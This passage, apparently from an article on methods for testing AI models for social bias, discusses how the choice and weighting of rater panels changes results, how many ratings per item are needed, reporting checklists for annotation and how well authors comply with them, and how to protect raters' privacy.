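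The example is extreme, since rating studies have mostly found smaller average gaps between groups, and a real model's output would contain a mixture of items. But rankings can change a lot even when the raters stay the same. Bazaid and Zubiaga describe a 2023 competition to detect sexism in English and Spanish tweets, in which six raters of varied age and gender labelled each tweet. One team came first when the organisers scored systems against the majority labels, but 14th to 16th when they scored them against the full spread of labels. Part of the drop may reflect how well the team's system could express uncertainty, which only the second score rewards.

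### Weighting to a population

One apparently neutral solution is to weight each group by its share of a population. If 80% of a country's people belong to A, the share of the population that would call one of model X's items a stereotype is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64

Researchers can estimate this without a panel that is 80% A. They can recruit 50 people from each group, then count each answer from A 1.6 times and each answer from B 0.4 times.

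Weighting corrects for a panel that doesn't match the population, but the larger group can still outvote the smaller one. For model Y's items, the weighted rate is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.46. If the researchers count an item as a stereotype when more than half the population would, all 40 of model X's items count and none of model Y's do, although 70% of group B recognise each one as a stereotype. In a country that was 20% A, the result would be reversed.

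The researchers also have to choose the population. They can't do this by arithmetic, because the choice depends on whose judgement they think should count. If they want to know whether a stereotype is widespread in Brazil, the people of Brazil are the obvious choice. If they want to know whether a chatbot's joke offends, they might choose the chatbot's users, everyone in the countries where a company sells it, or the people the joke is about. Röttger and colleagues cite a team that asked women journalists to label harassment aimed at women journalists. This gives no weight to most of the public, which is reasonable if the aim is to protect the journalists, but less so if it is to find out what the public would tolerate.

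Researchers can't avoid this value judgement, but they can let readers make a different one by reporting each group's result. A reader who knows that the figures are 70% for A and 40% for B can work out the result for a country that is half A (55%) or use the figure for B alone. Neither is possible if the paper gives only the weighted figure of 64%.

### What to fix and what to report

Opinion pollsters read the same question to everyone, but they don't train people to give the same answer. Bias researchers can do likewise, by standardising how they collect judgements and reporting how the judgements vary:

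| Part of the test | Fix before rating starts | Publish with the results |
|---|---|---|
| Definition and question | One definition, with separate questions about whether a stereotype exists, offends or harms | The full wording, and who wrote it |
| Scale | The same scale and cut-off for every model | Results at other reasonable cut-offs |
| Recruitment | Which groups to recruit, how many people from each, and who is eligible | Who took part and whom the team excluded |
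| Ratings | Checks for carelessness | Rater-level data where this is safe, and the spread of ratings for each item |
| Ranking of models | The main panel and its weights | Rankings under other panels and weights |

Fixing the panel in advance prevents a team from later choosing whichever panel makes its model look best. Even when the definition is fixed, its author has some power over the result, as the Swedish experts who defined misogyny did. Publishing the definition at least allows another team to have the same items judged under a different one.

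A company that needs an enforceable rule can use both kinds of labelling in turn. It could first survey the people its decisions affect and write the rule from their answers. Trained raters would then apply the rule, and the company would publish how often a majority of each surveyed group would have decided differently. Users would get consistent decisions and could see whose views the rule overrides.

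### How many raters this takes

Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative range of beliefs about each item takes dozens of raters, if not hundreds. In the invented example, researchers would need about 40 raters from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that 70% of group A but only 40% of group B call a particular item a stereotype.

They would need far fewer ratings per item just to rank the two models. With one rating for each of the 40 items, each from a different member of A, the expected gap between the models is 12 flags, with a standard deviation of about 4. The average across items can be fairly precise even when the estimate for any single item is not. But the ratings have to come from different people, as the reanalysis of POPQUORN showed.

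Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare the choice to reviewing a restaurant by asking either 1,000 people to try one meal each or 20 people to try the same 50 meals. The first suits a test that only checks whether a model matches the majority label, and the second suits one that measures the range of opinion. Most researchers use one to five raters per item, and Korn and Welty think this is often too few for either purpose.

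Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even five to ten ratings per item weren't enough for many common measures. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if researchers chose the right measure and, in nearly every case, collected more than ten ratings per item. Both findings came from simulated comparisons between a good model and a slightly worse one.

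Both studies treated each item's ratings as independent of other items' ratings, although in practice the same people usually rate many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this by tracking individual raters in real datasets. For a measure based on the full spread of labels in DICES, the best use of 1,000 ratings changed from 40 raters on each of 25 items to 100 raters on each of 10. In a large collection of social media comments, the number of ratings needed to compare models by majority label rose from 500 to 2,500.

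In these simulations, the researchers created the worse model by randomly changing 30% of the better model's responses. Detecting a subtler difference would need more data. Ten items also can't cover stereotypes about caste, religion, age and disability, however many people rate them. A team with money for 4,000 ratings could collect 40 from each of two groups on 50 items, but it might do better to collect a few from each group on several hundred items, then spend the rest on the items where people disagree. The first round would miss some disputes by chance, since three members of B would all say no to one of model X's items about 22% of the time.

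### What existing checklists ask for

Researchers who want to report more about their raters already have several templates to follow. In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, which are short descriptions of a language dataset that cover the people who wrote the texts and those who labelled them. Díaz and colleagues designed CrowdWorkSheets for labelling by crowdworkers. Its questions cover the wording of the task, the choice of raters, the platform and pay, the analysis of disagreement, and the release of the data. Researchers who complete it also state how individual answers relate to the final labels and whether raters can later withdraw their answers.

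Two of the questions are unusually direct about values, requiring researchers to say whether any perspectives deserve priority and whether any "would be harmful to include". In a worked example, Díaz and colleagues imagine a team that labels 20,000 tweets for toxicity. The team gives priority to people who have experienced online harassment, and excludes anyone who fails to label as toxic certain tweets that the team finds unambiguous. This would remove careless and hateful raters, but perhaps also some who understood a tweet better than the team did. Readers of the completed form could at least see that the team had used its own judgement to decide who could be a rater.

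ACL Rolling Review, which manages peer review for the main conferences on language technology, has the checklist with the most force. Authors have to say whether they reported the full instructions to raters, how they recruited and paid them, how they obtained consent, and whether an ethics board approved the work. They also have to say whether they reported raters' basic demographic and geographic characteristics. The guidance recommends a data statement that names the population the data is meant to represent. Authors who study bias in models should also state which definition of bias they use. An author may answer "No" to any question and give a reason, but a paper that systematically lacks answers or reasons can be rejected without review.

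The checklist has no question about rater-level data, agreement between raters, results under a different panel, or the authors' backgrounds. An author could therefore answer "Yes" to every question and still publish only majority labels.

Health researchers have had such questions for longer. In 2007, Allison Tong, Peter Sainsbury and Jonathan Craig published COREQ, a 32-item checklist for studies that use interviews or focus groups. Eight items concern the research team, including the interviewer's gender, occupation, training, and biases or assumptions. In 2014, Bridget O'Brien and colleagues published SRQR, a 21-item checklist for qualitative research in general. One item covers researchers' characteristics and how these may have interacted with the questions, methods and results. Reviewers of positionality statements in computing usually found this link missing. Few bias tests use interviews,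 but the SRQR item would suit the people who write labelling rules quite well.

### Whether authors comply

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined whether papers report these things. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 rating tasks from 1,603 papers, published between 2018 and 2025 at conferences and in a journal connected with the ACL. On 72 tasks that people had also coded, the model agreed with the final human answers about as well as the individual coders agreed with one another. The table compares 2018–2021 with 2022–2025 because ACL Rolling Review's checklist appeared in 2022.

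| Detail reported | Tasks, 2018–2021 | Tasks, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable labelling guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Training of raters | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Raters' language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Reporting of gender and age increased about eightfold or more, but each was still missing from over 90% of the later tasks. The checklist may have had little to do with the increase. Reporting in general was already improving before 2022, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no substantial jump that year and slower improvement afterwards. They suggest that the checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading. An earlier checklist from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, may also have made authors more aware of the issue in 2021.

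Some of the missing details don't matter much, since many of these tasks had nothing to do with bias. A rater's gender is unlikely to affect how fluent they find a translation. But papers on hate speech, bias, humour and other social topics weren't systematically better at reporting overall, though they gave raters' demographics somewhat more often. Papers that used raters to evaluate models, where the judgements decide which model does better, reported less about them than papers that used raters to build datasets.

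The figures for education need more caution. Reporting appeared to rise from 22% to 47% of tasks, but Gemini was told to count education as reported whenever a paper described its raters as experts, and such descriptions also became much more common. Very few papers preserved disagreement in their final labels. From 2022 on, authors used a majority vote in 12% of tasks and kept the distribution of labels in 0.6%. For most tasks, Gemini found no method of settling disagreements.

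Publishing completed checklists may improve compliance. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announces that each paper accepted at EMNLP 2025 and later ACL-family conferences will appear with its checklist. Readers can then see whether the authors skipped a question or had a reason for answering no. The audit ends in 2025, too early to show whether publishing the checklists has improved compliance.

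### Privacy of raters

Researchers sometimes have good reason not to report raters' backgrounds. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that papers on subjective topics report raters' age, gender, nationality and politics, but warn against collecting sensitive details that a study doesn't need. Díaz and colleagues add that publishing such details can make raters identifiable even without their names.

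Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce part of a 2023 study by Haber and others on online attacks as an example of comprehensive reporting. The study lists the nationalities, ethnicities, languages, genders and ages of its 14 raters. One was Minang, one Javanese and one from Flores. Separate totals like these reveal little. But if a team released every rating together with the rater's ethnicity, anyone who knew that a Minang friend had done the work could look up how that friend rated each comment. If the comments were about religion or politics, the rater could lose a job or suffer something worse.

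Larger panels don't solve the problem if the researchers record more traits. Two genders, five age bands, five ethnic groups and four levels of education make 200 combinations. If each of 100 raters were equally likely to have any of them, the chance that a given rater's combination was unique would be (199/200)⁹⁹, or about 61%. Real panels are less even, and raters from rare groups are more likely to be unique than those from common groups. The people whose views researchers most want to make visible are therefore the easiest to identify. Unique combinations also explain most of the gain from demographic details in the later study by Orlikowski and colleagues.

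Removing the link between a person's ratings would protect raters better, but it would destroy information. Pandita, Welty and colleagues, for example, needed to know which ratings came from the same person. Replacing each name with a random code keeps the link, but it doesn't protect raters who can be identified from the traits listed beside the code.

Researchers could publish the ratings with random codes in place of raters' names, leave out raters' traits, and give the results for each group in a separate table. Anyone who needs the ratings linked to traits could apply for access and promise not to identify anyone. The table should omit any group so small that its average would reveal someone's answers. But Munir and colleagues criticise leaving out small groups. They cite a finding that 42% of experiments excluded minorities while preparing the data, by dropping categories that contained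 few people.

Recruiting more people from small groups helps with both problems. If B makes up 5% of the population, a representative panel of 100 will contain about five members of B, too few to publish their answers safely or to estimate the group's opinion. A panel with 50 people from each group makes individual members of B harder to identify and provides a usable average for the group. Researchers can still weight B's answers to 5% when calculating a national figure. They should collect data only on the traits they plan to analyse, and tell raters beforehand exactly which answers will become public.
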